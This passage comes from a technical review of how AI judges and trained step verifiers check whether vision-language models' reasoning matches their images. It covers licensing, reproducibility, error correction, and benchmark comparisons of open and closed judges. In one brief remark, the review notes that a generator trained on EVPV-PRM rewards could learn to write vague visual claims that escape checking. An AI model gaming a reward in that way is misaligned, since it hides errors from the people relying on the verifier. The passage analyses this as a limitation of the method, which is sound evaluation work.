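Some regions get a model late or not at all. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached Bedrock's London region on 20 June 2025 (AWS, *Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet is now available on Amazon Bedrock in London*, 2025). By then its successor, Sonnet 4, was already on sale elsewhere, and AWS's list of regions for Sonnet 4 doesn't include London.

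Providers of closed models commonly forbid customers to train competing models on the outputs. A judge's verdicts are outputs, so a team that wants to use them as rewards or training labels should check the current terms first.

### What open weights solve

With an open-weight judge, a team can keep the images on its own machines, choose the temperature, and store a copy of the model that no provider can withdraw. Hosting services do retire open-weight models. Bedrock dropped Llama 3.2 11B, one of the judges in Khanbayov and Kurban's audit, on 7 July 2026, but anyone who has saved the parameters can still run it on suitable hardware.

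An open-weight model's name doesn't identify an exact copy. Qwen, the Alibaba team behind Qwen2.5-VL-72B, also publishes a compressed version that takes about 43 GB, less than a third of the original's size, and the two may give different verdicts. Two days after uploading the compressed version, the team changed the file that controls how images are prepared for the model. A study therefore needs to name the exact revision, which Hugging Face, the site that hosts the files, marks with a short code.

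Open weights also come with licence terms. Uppaal and colleagues list Qwen2.5-VL-72B under Apache 2.0, which permits almost any use, but this appears to be a mistake. Qwen gives the licence of the compressed version as "qwen", and a copy of the original model card on a hosting company's page, *Qwen2.5 VL 72B Instruct*, gives the same licence. In *Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct License?*, a Hugging Face user, radames, linked to the licence information for three sizes of the model and found Apache only for the 7B version. Uppaal and colleagues may have copied the 7B entry.

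The Qwen licence is permissive enough for most research. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen License Agreement 2024* (2024), which accompanies the text-only Qwen2.5-72B, lets users copy, modify and redistribute the model. A commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users needs a separate licence, and *Alibaba's Answer to DeepSeek* reports the same threshold for the vision model. A team that uses the model's outputs to train or improve a model and then releases that model must display "Built with Qwen" or "Improved using Qwen" in its documentation. If the same terms apply to the vision model, this requirement would cover a released generator that was trained with the judge's verdicts as rewards.

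If a user breaches the agreement, Alibaba Cloud can end it, and the user must then delete any stored copy of the model. Chinese law governs the agreement, and the courts of Hangzhou have exclusive jurisdiction.

### What a study should record

A later team can't repeat a judge-based measurement from the UPR alone. The study should publish:

1. The exact version of the judge and the service that ran it. For open weights, this means the revision code and any compression. Young's paper shows how easily the service becomes unclear: it describes the Sonnet 4 calls as going through Anthropic's own batch service and also through OpenRouter.
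2. The full prompt, the API version, the sampling settings and the number of runs per chain.
3. The dates of the runs. Newer names such as claude-sonnet-5-5 carry no date of their own.
4. Every reasoning chain with its image, and the judge's raw verdict on each sentence. Young released his prompts and the label for every case, so others can still analyse Sonnet 4's verdicts although they can no longer call the model.
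5. Human labels for individual sentences in a random sample of the chains.

A team can use a new judge to label the old generator's saved chains, so that the same judge evaluates both generators. If the team learns that its judge will soon be retired, it can run the old and new judges on the same chains before then. This shows how much the measured rate changes, but not which judge is more accurate.

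The human labels show how accurate each judge is. Suppose an old study reports a UPR of 12.5% for one generator, and a new study with a different judge reports 14.0% for another. On the human-labelled sentences, the old judge had a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, and the new one has 0.90 and 0.92. Rogan and Gladen's formula corrects the two rates to

$$\frac{0.125 + 0.95 - 1}{0.80 + 0.95 - 1} = 10.0\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.140 + 0.92 - 1}{0.90 + 0.92 - 1} = 7.3\%.$$

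The second generator looked less faithful, but its corrected error rate is lower. A judge may miss more of one generator's errors than another's, so each generator needs its own labelled sample. A gap of this size could still come from sampling error with the roughly 1,000 perception steps in Uppaal and colleagues' 300 chains.

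## Can open-weight judges match closed ones?

An open-weight judge lets a team keep its images private and use the same model indefinitely, but this is useful only if the model judges well enough. Uppaal and colleagues write that they have shown that strong open models "perform comparably to closed-source ones". Part of their evidence is the human study, where Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 0.66 and the two Claude models scored 0.66 and 0.69. The rest comes from an experiment with different detectors in the repair loop, where the open model did less well.

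### Swapping the detector

ThinkLite-VL answered the 300 MMVP questions without a detector, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the detector, and with Qwen2.5-VL-72B as the detector. Claude 4 Sonnet labelled the finished reasoning chains in all three cases.

| Detector | UPR | Accuracy | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4% | 35.0% | 105 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.7% | 39.7% | 119 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 2.1% | 32.0% | 96 |

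On visual faithfulness, the open detector did almost as well as Claude. If these chains have about 3.3 perception steps each, as in the human study, each UPR in the table is based on roughly 1,000 steps. The difference between 1.7% and 2.1% is then about four steps. Its margin of error is 1.2 percentage points, so it could easily be due to chance. The drop from 8.4% to 2.1% has a margin of about 2 points and is far too large to be due to chance.

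Qwen's 2.1% is also less suspect than Claude's 1.7%, because Claude 4 Sonnet, which labelled the repaired chains, comes from a different family than Qwen. If Qwen2.5-VL-72B had overlooked many errors because it is related to ThinkLite-VL, Claude should have found more errors in the repaired chains.

Accuracy is where the open detector fell behind. With Qwen, the generator gave 23 fewer correct answers than with Claude, and nine fewer than with no detector at all. The simplest way to estimate the sampling error treats each run as a separate sample of 300 questions:

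| Comparison | Difference in accuracy | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Claude against no detector | +4.7 points | −3.1 to +12.4 |
| Qwen against no detector | −3.0 points | −10.5 to +4.5 |
| Claude against Qwen | +7.7 points | 0.0 to +15.3 |

These ranges are probably too wide, since all three runs used the same questions. A better test looks only at the questions on which two runs had different results. If one run alone was right on $b$ questions and the other alone was right on $c$, the test statistic is

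$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}},$$

and a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the usual 5% level. Uppaal and colleagues report only totals, which give $b-c$ but not $b+c$. For Claude against Qwen, $b-c$ is 23, so the gap is significant if the runs had different results on at most 137 questions. Two completely unrelated runs with these accuracies would differ on about 139. Two runs of the same generator almost certainly differ on fewer, so Claude's advantage over Qwen is probably real.

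The loss from using Qwen as the detector, compared with using no detector, is much less certain. It would be statistically significant only if results differed on about 20 questions or fewer, and the detector may have changed several times that many chains. Using Claude as the detector led to a loss of the same size when OpenVLThinker was the generator.

A detector that raises false alarms can lower both UPR and accuracy. Suppose the generator correctly writes "the dog is facing left" and the detector rejects the sentence. The generator might replace it with "there is a dog in the picture", which is also true but doesn't help answer a question about direction. The UPR stays the same, but everything after the rewritten sentence changes. Uppaal and colleagues don't report how many sentences each detector flagged, so it's unclear whether this happened. Claude's rejections may also have given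 the generator more information about what Claude perceived in the image.

Their claim of comparable performance therefore holds for UPR in this test, but not for accuracy. They themselves call Qwen the "weaker" detector when discussing the swap.

### Judging steps in mathematical solutions

Researchers have tested a larger set of judges on VisualProcessBench, a benchmark of reasoning chains in which people labelled each step as correct or incorrect. Most of the questions are mathematical, with diagrams or tables, and come from DynaMath, MathVerse, MathVision and WeMath. The rest come from MMMU. A step can be wrong because of a misread diagram or an algebraic mistake, so the labels cover more than visual faithfulness. Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026) report in *Grounding the Score* that misread images are still the most common cause of errors.

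They report *macro-F1*, the average of the F1 score for correct steps and the F1 score for incorrect steps. A judge can't score well on this measure by accepting everything. If one step in five were wrong, a judge that accepted every step would have an F1 of 89 on correct steps and 0 on incorrect ones, for a macro-F1 of 44.

Wang and colleagues tested six general models with a prompt, first alone and then with extra visual evidence:

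| Judge | Access | Macro-F1 alone | With visual evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 67.1 | 68.6 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Vision | Closed | 62.8 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | Open | 58.5 | 65.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | Open | 58.2 | 59.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Open | 57.2 | 60.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Closed | 53.6 | 54.3 |

The best closed judge is 8.6 points ahead of the best open one, but the group averages differ by only about 3 points. The closed judges span 13.6 points, and GPT-4o-mini does worse than all three open Qwen models. Whether a model is closed is therefore a poor guide to how well it judges, and a team that replaced GPT-4o-mini with any of the three Qwen models would probably gain accuracy. Results were also mixed in the audit with planted visual errors, where the small open-weight Qwen2.5-VL-7B caught more errors than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

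The visual evidence in the last column comes from a method that Wang and colleagues call explicit visual premise verification:

1. The generator states which visual fact, if any, each step depends on, such as "the radius is 2".
2. A separate trained model reads the image once and lists its numbers, geometric relations and parts in a fixed format.
3. Software compares the generator's claims with that list and gives each claim a support score between 0 and 1.
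4. The geometric mean of these scores measures how reliable the chain's visual claims are. One badly supported claim lowers it sharply: scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.05 have an ordinary average of 0.69 but a geometric mean of 0.44.
5. The judge sees the extracted list and gives each step a verdict of +1 or −1. If the step depends on the image, the software multiplies the verdict by a factor between 0 and 1, which is small when reliability is low.

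Qwen3-VL-235B gained 6.9 points when the method showed it extracted facts and multiplied its verdicts by a positive number. That was enough to pass Doubao's score without the method and come within 2 points of Gemini's. Multiplying by a positive number can't change a verdict's sign, so if the researchers counted every positive score as "correct", the whole gain must have come from showing the judge the facts. That would be useful to know, because a list of facts is easy to add to any judge's prompt.

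The gain may not carry over to other settings. The other two open judges gained only 1.0 and 2.8 points. The extraction model learned from facts that Qwen3-VL-235B itself wrote with access to correct solutions, and the training images were mostly geometry figures and tables. Photographs contain many details that don't fit a list of lengths and angles.

### Choosing the response with fewer hallucinations

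In the next two benchmarks, judges pick the better of two whole responses, so random guessing scores 50%. Neither benchmark tests whether a judge can find the false sentence, but both have a subset of comparisons that tests something close to visual faithfulness.

*Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 judges on 425 pairs of responses, with several criteria applied to each pair one at a time. Nine doctoral students made the human comparisons, with three students judging each pair. The researchers kept a comparison only if all three agreed, or if two agreed and the third called it a tie. The "no hallucination" criterion covers visual and factual errors. "Visual grounding" covers whether a response refers to relevant details in the image, so a response can do well on it and still get a detail wrong.

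The benchmark includes both detectors from the MMVP experiment:

| Judge | Access | No hallucination: open-ended / reasoning | Visual grounding: open-ended / reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Closed | 75.7% / 82.8% | 69.6% / 74.1% |
| o3 | Closed | 72.9% / 84.2% | 74.6% / 67.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Closed | 63.5% / 65.5% | 74.6% / 74.1% |
| GPT-4o | Closed | 65.8% / 55.2% | 71.9% / 61.7% |
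| MiMo-VL-7B | Open | 64.1% / 70.7% | 63.0% / 59.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Open | 58.6% / 56.9% | 63.4% / 60.5% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet clearly beat Qwen2.5-VL-72B on visual grounding. Its lead was smaller and less certain on hallucinations, which matter more here. The percentages imply that the hallucination results cover 181 open-ended comparisons and 58 reasoning comparisons. Claude was right on 153 of these 239 and Qwen on 139, a difference of 5.9 percentage points with a margin of error of almost 9.

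How Xiong and colleagues chose the pairs may also have made Claude look worse. To keep only hard cases, they discarded every pair on which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all preferred the same response. That removed many pairs that all three would have got right. It probably had less effect on the scores of other models, including the open ones.

GPT-5 and o3 weren't part of that filter, and they are well ahead of every open judge on hallucinations. The best open judge on this criterion was MiMo-VL-7B, which did at least as well as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It has about a tenth as many parameters as Qwen2.5-VL-72B, so a smaller open model may be a better judge than a larger one.

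*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) compared open and closed judges on four tasks with 1,000 pairs each. Three tasks involve generated or edited images, and in the fourth the judge compares two pieces of reasoning about an image. The best judge, Gemini 3 Pro, agreed with the human preference on 74% to 80% of pairs, depending on the task, while people agreed with each other on over 90%.

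Some of the reasoning pairs contain two correct answers, one with sound reasoning and one with major reasoning errors. These pairs are the closest to the problem here, because the judge can't pick the better response by checking the answers. The CVPR supplement to *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (2026) gives 112 such pairs in which both responses are text only. All three annotators had to agree on whether the reasoning was sound.

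| Judge | Access | Average over four tasks | All reasoning pairs | Sound against flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | 76.3% | 79.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 72.2% | 70.2% | 75.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 70.9% | 66.6% | 63.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Open | 64.6% | 56.6% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | Open | 62.9% | 55.9% | 55.8% |
| GPT-4o | Closed | 59.7% | 51.9% | 55.8% |
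| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Open | 59.0% | 50.0% | 53.6% |

With 112 pairs, each score in the last column has a margin of error of about 8 or 9 points. Qwen2.5-VL-72B can't be distinguished from chance, and even Qwen3-VL-32B is only slightly better. GPT-5's 15-point lead over Qwen3-VL-32B is large enough to be convincing. The annotators looked for major errors of any kind, so the benchmark doesn't show how much of this lead comes from better vision rather than better logic.

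The other reasoning pairs are a weaker test of faithfulness. In many of them, one answer is wrong. In others, only one response contains images, and every judge strongly favoured that response. GPT-5 was right in 88% of these mixed pairs when people preferred the response with images, but in only 39% when they preferred the one without.

Running an open judge repeatedly doesn't close the gap. When Hu and colleagues used the majority of nine verdicts on each pair, the Qwen3-VL models didn't improve, while the GPT and Gemini models they tested gained about one point.

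### Open models released in 2026

All the open judges discussed so far date from 2025 or earlier. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) includes newer ones among the 27 judges it tests on records of AI agents using computers and phones. Each record contains screenshots and the agent's actions and explanations, and the judge decides whether the agent completed its task. Three people labelled each of the 1,019 records, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. A harder subset of 284 records consists mostly of cases on which the annotators disagreed.

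| Judge | Access | Accuracy | Failed runs caught | Failed runs caught, hard subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 89.7% | 88.9% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 89.5% | 87.8% | 67.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | Open | 85.9% | 79.2% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Open | 85.8% | 78.6% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | Closed | 81.0% | 69.0% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | Open | 74.0% | 54.9% | 2.5% |

Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen3.5, both released in early 2026, are within 4 points of the best closed judge in overall accuracy. They are far better than Qwen3-VL-235B, which approved nearly every failed run in the hard subset. Their main weakness is on hard cases, where they caught only 42% to 44% of failures, compared with about 70% for Claude Opus 4.8. A judge that missed perception errors as often would produce a UPR that was too low.

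That comparison is only suggestive, because deciding whether an agent finished its task is quite different from checking a sentence against a picture. The judges mostly relied on the text. When Sun and colleagues removed the agent's explanations and actions, accuracy fell by 7.2 points on average, but changing which screenshots the judges saw changed it by less than half a point. The high scores therefore don't show that the new open models read images well.

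None of these benchmarks measures visual faithfulness step by step. The human study by Uppaal and colleagues does, but its newest open judge is Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen3.5 may be much better at this task than their predecessors, but a team that wants to use one should first test it on planted visual errors and a sample of human-labelled sentences.

### Where an open judge is good enough

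*Ranking generators.* An open judge is a reasonable choice when the differences between generators are large. It can be less accurate than a closed judge and still rank them correctly if it makes similar mistakes on each. Suppose two generators have true error rates of 10% and 15%. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 would produce measured rates of 12.5% and 16.3% on average. A weaker judge, with a sensitivity of 0.60 and the same specificity, would produce 10.5% and 13.3%. The order is the same but the gap is smaller, so the weaker judge needs about 1.6 times as many perception steps to establish the order with the same confidence. A team that runs the judge on its own hardware can often process the extra steps.

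When ranking generators, the judge's model family matters more than whether its weights are open. All four generators that Uppaal and colleagues tested come from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A Qwen judge might overlook some of the same errors in all four, which would have little effect on how they compare. But it might catch more errors in a generator from another family and unfairly rank that generator lower.

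To measure an absolute rate with either kind of judge, the team needs human labels to correct the measured rate. A weaker judge makes the corrected rate less precise because Rogan and Gladen's formula divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus one. With the invented figures above, that divisor is 0.55 for the weaker judge and 0.75 for the stronger one, so the same uncertainty in the measured rate makes the corrected rate about 36% more uncertain with the weaker judge. But a saved copy of an open model doesn't change, so the team can reuse the human labels for later measurements on similar chains from the same generator. Over several years of repeated measurements, this could outweigh the loss of precision.

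For steering generation, the evidence favours a strong closed judge. In the only direct comparison, the open detector cut the UPR about as much as Claude did, but the generator gave 23 fewer correct answers. A team that has to use an open detector should run the generator with and without it on questions with known answers, and keep the detector only if accuracy doesn't fall.

MMVP's 300 questions are too few for that check. Detecting a true loss of 3 percentage points with 80% probability takes about 1,300 questions if the detector changes the result on 15% of them. MMEvalPro's 2,200 questions would be enough, and Uppaal and colleagues have already run the loop on them with Claude as the detector. Repeating that run with Qwen would show much more clearly whether the loss on MMVP was due to chance.

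## Can small verifiers trained for the task replace the large judge?

The judges discussed so far are general models that follow a prompt. A trained step verifier only scores reasoning steps, so it can be much smaller. With 7 or 8 billion parameters, it takes up 14 to 16 GB of memory, compared with 144 GB for Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Despite its small size, VisualPRM-8B caught more planted visual errors than all but one of the closed judges in Khanbayov and Kurban's audit.

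The verifier reads the image, the question and the reasoning chain up to step $t$, and returns the probability $u_t$ that this step is correct. Developers start from a small general VLM and fine-tune it on chains with labelled steps, where $y_t$ is 1 for a correct step and 0 for a wrong one. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \big[\,y_t \log u_t + (1-y_t)\log(1-u_t)\,\big].$$

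Confident mistakes add the most to the loss. If a step is wrong and the verifier gives it a 0.9 probability of being correct, that step adds 2.3 to the loss. A probability of 0.1 would have added only 0.1.

*VisualPRM* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) puts a slot for a plus or minus sign after each reasoning step and uses the probability of a plus as the step's score. The model scores the whole chain in one pass without writing text, whereas a prompted judge writes its verdicts token by token. A probability also lets a team choose its own cutoff. A low cutoff, such as flagging only steps below 0.2, causes fewer false alarms than a higher one but misses more errors.

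### Labels from sampled continuations

VisualPRM's training data contain about 400,000 solutions with 2 million steps, far too many for people to label. Instead, a model continues each solution 16 times from the step in question, and software compares the final answers with the known correct one. The step's score is

$$c_i = \frac{\text{continuations that reach the correct answer}}{16},$$

and the step counts as correct if $c_i$ is above zero. This method needs no stronger model, but it does need known answers and about 32 million continuations.

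The rule is lenient because a step counts as correct if at least one of 16 continuations succeeds. If each continuation has a 5% chance of recovering from a wrong step, that step will be labelled correct 56% of the time. On a multiple-choice question with four options, blind guessing would produce that label 99% of the time. A step that cuts the number of successful continuations from 12 to 2 also counts as correct. Wang, Gao and colleagues tried a stricter threshold, but the verifier got worse. They also tried labelling a step by whether it raised or lowered the success rate, which reduced macro-F1 from 62.0 to 55.0. They attribute the drop to noise in the labels.

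A more basic problem for visual faithfulness is that the label records whether the model can still reach the correct answer, and it often can after a false description. A mistake about the background doesn't stop a model from solving the problem. The model that writes the continuations also sees the image, so it may correct a wrong count without comment. Conversely, a true description is labelled "wrong" if the problem is too hard for that model. A verifier trained on these labels therefore learns to recognise steps that lead to a wrong answer. This is closer to the task of Uppaal and colleagues' detector, which ignores irrelevant visual mistakes, than to what the UPR measures.

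Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Athena*, reduce the noise by using two models to write continuations, with 3 billion and 72 billion parameters. They keep only the steps that both models label the same way, because the strong model may recover from a wrong step and the weak one may fail after a correct step. They tested this on 50 text-only mathematics problems with a different pair of models. The weak model's labels were 78.2% accurate, the strong model's 83.4%, and the labels on which both agreed 94.1%.

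Athena-PRM, a verifier trained on about 5,000 filtered examples, was nearly as good at choosing between answers as one trained on 300,000 unfiltered examples. Producing the smaller dataset took about 1/45 of the computing time. Filtering explains only part of this result, since training on 5,000 randomly chosen examples gave 73.6% accuracy on MathVista, compared with 74.8% for the filtered ones. Athena-PRM also benefited from earlier training on about 600,000 problems, in which it learned to predict whether whole solutions were right. The filter also doesn't solve the problem with irrelevant visual mistakes, because both models can still reach the correct answer after making one.

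### Checking visual claims against a list of facts

Explicit visual premise verification, which improved several prompted judges in the last section, handles visual claims separately. Wang, Guan and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter verifier, EVPV-PRM, to use with it.

The facts come from a second 7-billion-parameter model, the *extractor*, which gives each one a confidence between 0 and 1. Software compares the generator's declared claims with these facts and gives each claim $j$ a support score $p_j$:

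- For a number within 15% of the extracted value, the score is the extractor's confidence in that value.
- For a relation ("AB is perpendicular to CD") or a structure (a cone on top of a cylinder), the score is the confidence multiplied by the overlap between the words that name the objects.
- A clear claim with no matching fact scores 0.
- A claim that the software can't interpret scores 0.5.

The reliability of a chain with $M$ claims is the geometric mean of these scores,

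$$r = \exp\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\log(\epsilon + p_j)\right), \qquad \epsilon = 10^{-6},$$

where the tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents the logarithm of zero. The reliability then determines a factor called the gate:

$$\alpha(r) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(r-0.5)}}.$$

The software converts the verifier's probability $u_t$ into a reward of $2u_t - 1$, which ranges from −1 to 1. It multiplies this reward by $\alpha(r)$ only if the step relies on a visual claim.

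Suppose a chain about a cylinder makes three visual claims. The radius is 3 cm ($p = 0.95$), the height is 8 cm ($p = 0.92$), and a hole runs through the middle. The extractor found no hole, so the third claim scores 0. The reliability is

$$r = (0.95 \times 0.92 \times 0.000001)^{1/3} \approx 0.0096,$$

which gives a gate of about 0.007. If the verifier had given each visual step a probability of 0.9, their rewards would fall from 0.8 to 0.006. The result depends heavily on how the third claim fails:

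| Third claim | Support | Reliability | Gate | Reward of each visual step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| Too vague to interpret | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Unsupported | 0 | 0.01 | 0.007 | 0.006 |

The steps about the radius and height also lose their rewards, although both are true. The reliability score applies to the whole chain, a limitation that Wang, Guan and colleagues acknowledge. It can help to choose between complete chains, but a repair loop can't use it to find which sentence to rewrite. The vague claim lowers the chain's score very little, so a developer who used these scores as training rewards might end up with a generator that writes vague claims.

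Some errors also pass the matching rules. Because of the 15% tolerance, a generator that counts seven objects where there are eight gets full credit. The published formula for relations ignores the order of the objects, so "angle A is greater than angle B" gets the same support as the reverse.

The extractor also makes mistakes. When people checked its lists for 534 problems, 82% of the listed facts were right, and the lists included 92% of the facts needed for a solution. A true claim scores 0 if the matching fact is missing from the list. If the extractor misses facts independently of one another, a chain with three true claims has a 23% chance of having at least one scored 0, which removes nearly all the reward for its visual steps.

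The method also relies on the generator to declare its visual claims. In an audit of 1,780 steps, generators declared none for 5.9% of the steps that needed one. The rate was 10.6% for an 8-billion-parameter generator and 1.2% for one with 38 billion. The gate doesn't apply to those steps, so an undeclared misreading of the image keeps its full reward.

### How accurate are the verifiers?

The main comparison uses VisualProcessBench, the mostly mathematical reasoning chains with human labels described in the last section. Two further verifiers have scores on it. *TIM-PRM* (2025) trains a verifier to use tools. The verifier generates an open question about the image, such as what shape a graph has, and only then compares the answer with the step. This should make it less likely to accept a false claim in the step. *VRPRM* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2025) trains a verifier to write out its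 reasoning before it scores.

| Verifier or judge | Main source of training labels or examples | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| TIM-PRM-8B | Checks written by a strong teacher model | 61.7 |
| VisualPRM-8B | 16 continuations per step | 62.0 |
| Athena-PRM (7B) | Continuations from a 3B and a 72B model | 65.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | – | 67.1 |
| EVPV-PRM (7B) | VisualPRM's labels, plus facts from a 235B model | 67.5 |
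| VRPRM | 5,500 examples with written reasoning and 40,000 without | 69.2 |

EVPV-PRM matches Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best prompted judge that Wang, Guan and colleagues tested. But the comparison may be unfair to the prompted judges. Wang, Guan and colleagues report 53.6 for GPT-4o-mini and 57.2 for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, while Wang, Gao and colleagues had measured 57.9 and 60.5 for the same models on the same benchmark. If a different prompt or setup could also raise Gemini's score by 3 or 4 points, Gemini would beat EVPV-PRM and might beat VRPRM.

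Athena-PRM's lead over VisualPRM comes from the three smaller parts, where it scores 10 to 16 points higher. On MathVerse and MathVision, which supply about 61% of the solutions, it scores slightly lower.

A macro-F1 of 67 is also fairly low for practical use. A verifier that misses half of the wrong steps and flags one in six correct steps would score about 67 on this benchmark, where 32% of the steps labelled correct or incorrect are wrong. If it checked 1,000 perception steps with the same error rates, and 100 of those steps were unfaithful, it would flag 50 unfaithful steps and 150 faithful ones. The measured rate of unfaithful steps would be 20% instead of 10%, and three out of four flags would be wrong. In a repair loop, most of the sentences the generator rewrote would already have been correct.

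Other combinations of misses and false alarms give the same score. A perception step may also be easier to check than a step in a proof. Gemini 2.5 Pro does no better on this benchmark, so the same caution applies to it. A team can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold for flagging a step, but it needs labelled perception steps to choose a sensible threshold.

### What the extracted facts contribute

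Wang, Guan and colleagues removed or damaged parts of EVPV-PRM's input to see what it relies on:

| Input | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Image and extracted facts | 67.5 |
| Image and a caption instead of facts | 63.4 |
| Image only | 62.1 |
| Image and shuffled facts | 59.8 |
| Facts only | 54.9 |
| Neither | 48.2 |

Without the facts, the verifier is about as accurate as VisualPRM. It also uses the image, since its score drops 12.5 points without it. By contrast, the prompted judges that Zou and colleagues tested lost at most about 4 points of accuracy without the image, although their task was to choose between whole answers.

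The verifier can be misled by its own evidence, since it performs worse with shuffled facts than with none. In another test, the researchers randomly changed a growing share of the entries. Every judge they tested became steadily less accurate, although changing a small share had only a mild effect.

Deleting facts from the list lowered the score to 35.8, far below the 62.1 without any facts. Accepting every step would score about 41. Missing information can't explain this result, so some other part of the setup probably failed.

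As with the prompted judges, the gain from the facts can't come from the gate, because the gate never changes a reward's sign. The published formula for the verifier lists only the image, question and steps as inputs, but the facts must reach it somehow, because removing them changes its labels.

Adding the method to six prompted judges improved their scores by between 0.7 points (GPT-4o-mini) and 6.9 points (Qwen3-VL-235B). The average gain was 4.2 points on DynaMath but only 0.7 on MMMU, which covers many subjects besides mathematics. The smaller gain on MMMU is consistent with the extractor's training on geometry figures and tables, but EVPV-PRM loses more on MMMU without the extracted facts (13 points) than on DynaMath (3 points). Because these results conflict and the MMMU part has only 267 solutions, they don't show how well the extractor handles other kinds of image.

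### The large model moves into training

EVPV-PRM and its extractor together need about 28 GB of memory and no outside service. But the extractor was trained on lists of facts that Qwen3-VL-235B wrote for 26,454 problems, given the correct solutions. The large model also rewrote the lists for 5,832 further problems to provide pairs of better and worse examples. The cost is modest because it is paid only once. At $0.007 per call, the price of one verdict in the earlier cost example, the first 26,454 lists would cost about $185, while checking every chain in a single training run came to $5,600.

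The extractor may also learn the large model's systematic errors. If Qwen3-VL-235B consistently misreads a certain kind of diagram, the extractor learns to misread it too, and a true claim about such a diagram then looks unsupported. VisualPRM uses known answers instead of a larger teacher, but the resulting labels don't directly describe the image.

*ProJudge* (Ai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o, a closed model, to help produce 173,354 training examples from mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. Some were made by adding errors to correct solutions with GPT-4o, but most were solutions written by other models, with steps labelled by GPT-4o. The test set had 2,400 solutions with 50,118 human-labelled steps. Fine-tuning InternVL2.5-8B raised its accuracy on these steps from 25.6% to 84.5%, almost the same as GPT-4o's 85.1%.

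Accepting every step would be enough to achieve most of that increase, since only 21.6% of the steps are wrong and a judge that did so would score 78.4%. The fine-tuned model scores 6 points above that, and GPT-4o scores 7 points above it. The untrained model's 25.6% is close to what it would get by rejecting every step, which suggests that it misunderstood the task or failed to answer in the required format. All these judges received the correct final answer, which Uppaal and colleagues' judge doesn't need.

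The judges had to name the type of each error. The fine-tuned model correctly identified 31.0% of visual misreadings, compared with 9.6% for GPT-4o, so a small model can do better than its teacher on this kind of error. However, it still failed to identify more than two thirds of them.

### Other images, tasks and generators

VisualProcessBench is mostly mathematics and its labels cover errors of every kind, so a good score on it is weak evidence that a verifier works on photographs or catches visual errors in particular. The best evidence from less mathematical images comes from the planted-error audit, where VisualPRM caught 89% of the visual errors on HallusionBench, compared with 69% on charts.

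Some developers train verifiers specifically on perception. *Training Vision-Language Process Reward Models for Test-Time Scaling in Multimodal Reasoning* (Ong, Pala and colleagues, 2025) trains a verifier to detect errors made while reading the image, and tests it on visual puzzles as well as mathematics. The paper reports that this training leads to better choices between candidate answers. It also finds that scoring complete answers can work better than using the verifier to choose each step as the generator writes. But the 7-billion-parameter version scored only 58.6 on VisualProcessBench.

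*Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (2026) is closest in purpose to the visual-faithfulness judge. It trains a verifier to assess the perceptual claims in a reasoning chain step by step, and uses the scores as feedback in reinforcement learning.

Training a judge for one task can make it worse at a closely related one. Wu, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained a 30-billion-parameter model to give verdicts on single images, such as whether an image was safe, then tested it on choosing the safer of two images. Its macro-F1 fell from 73.1 before training to 49.4 after fine-tuning on labelled examples. A version trained by reinforcement learning to reason before giving its verdict scored 82.2.

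Those judges rated whole images, so the numbers don't apply to step verifiers. But VisualPRM, Athena-PRM and EVPV-PRM all learned from labelled examples, so their accuracy could drop if they were used to judge whether a sentence is true of the image instead of whether a step is correct.

The choice of generator matters too. A common use of verifiers is to have a generator answer each question eight times and keep the answer with the best-scoring chain. Wang, Liu and colleagues report results for two generators, which average as follows over seven benchmarks:

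| Generator | One answer | Most common of 8 | VisualPRM's choice | Athena-PRM's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 42.6% | 45.9% | 45.1% | 48.7% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 32.8% | 36.0% | 41.2% | 39.2% |

Each verifier did better than the other on the model family it is more closely related to. Athena-PRM is a fine-tuned Qwen model, and the solutions in VisualPRM's training data came from InternVL2.5 models. For the Qwen generator, taking the most common answer, which needs no verifier, worked slightly better than using VisualPRM. VisualPRM's figures come from its developers' own runs, so the small differences aren't reliable. These tests also measure only answer accuracy, not visual faithfulness.

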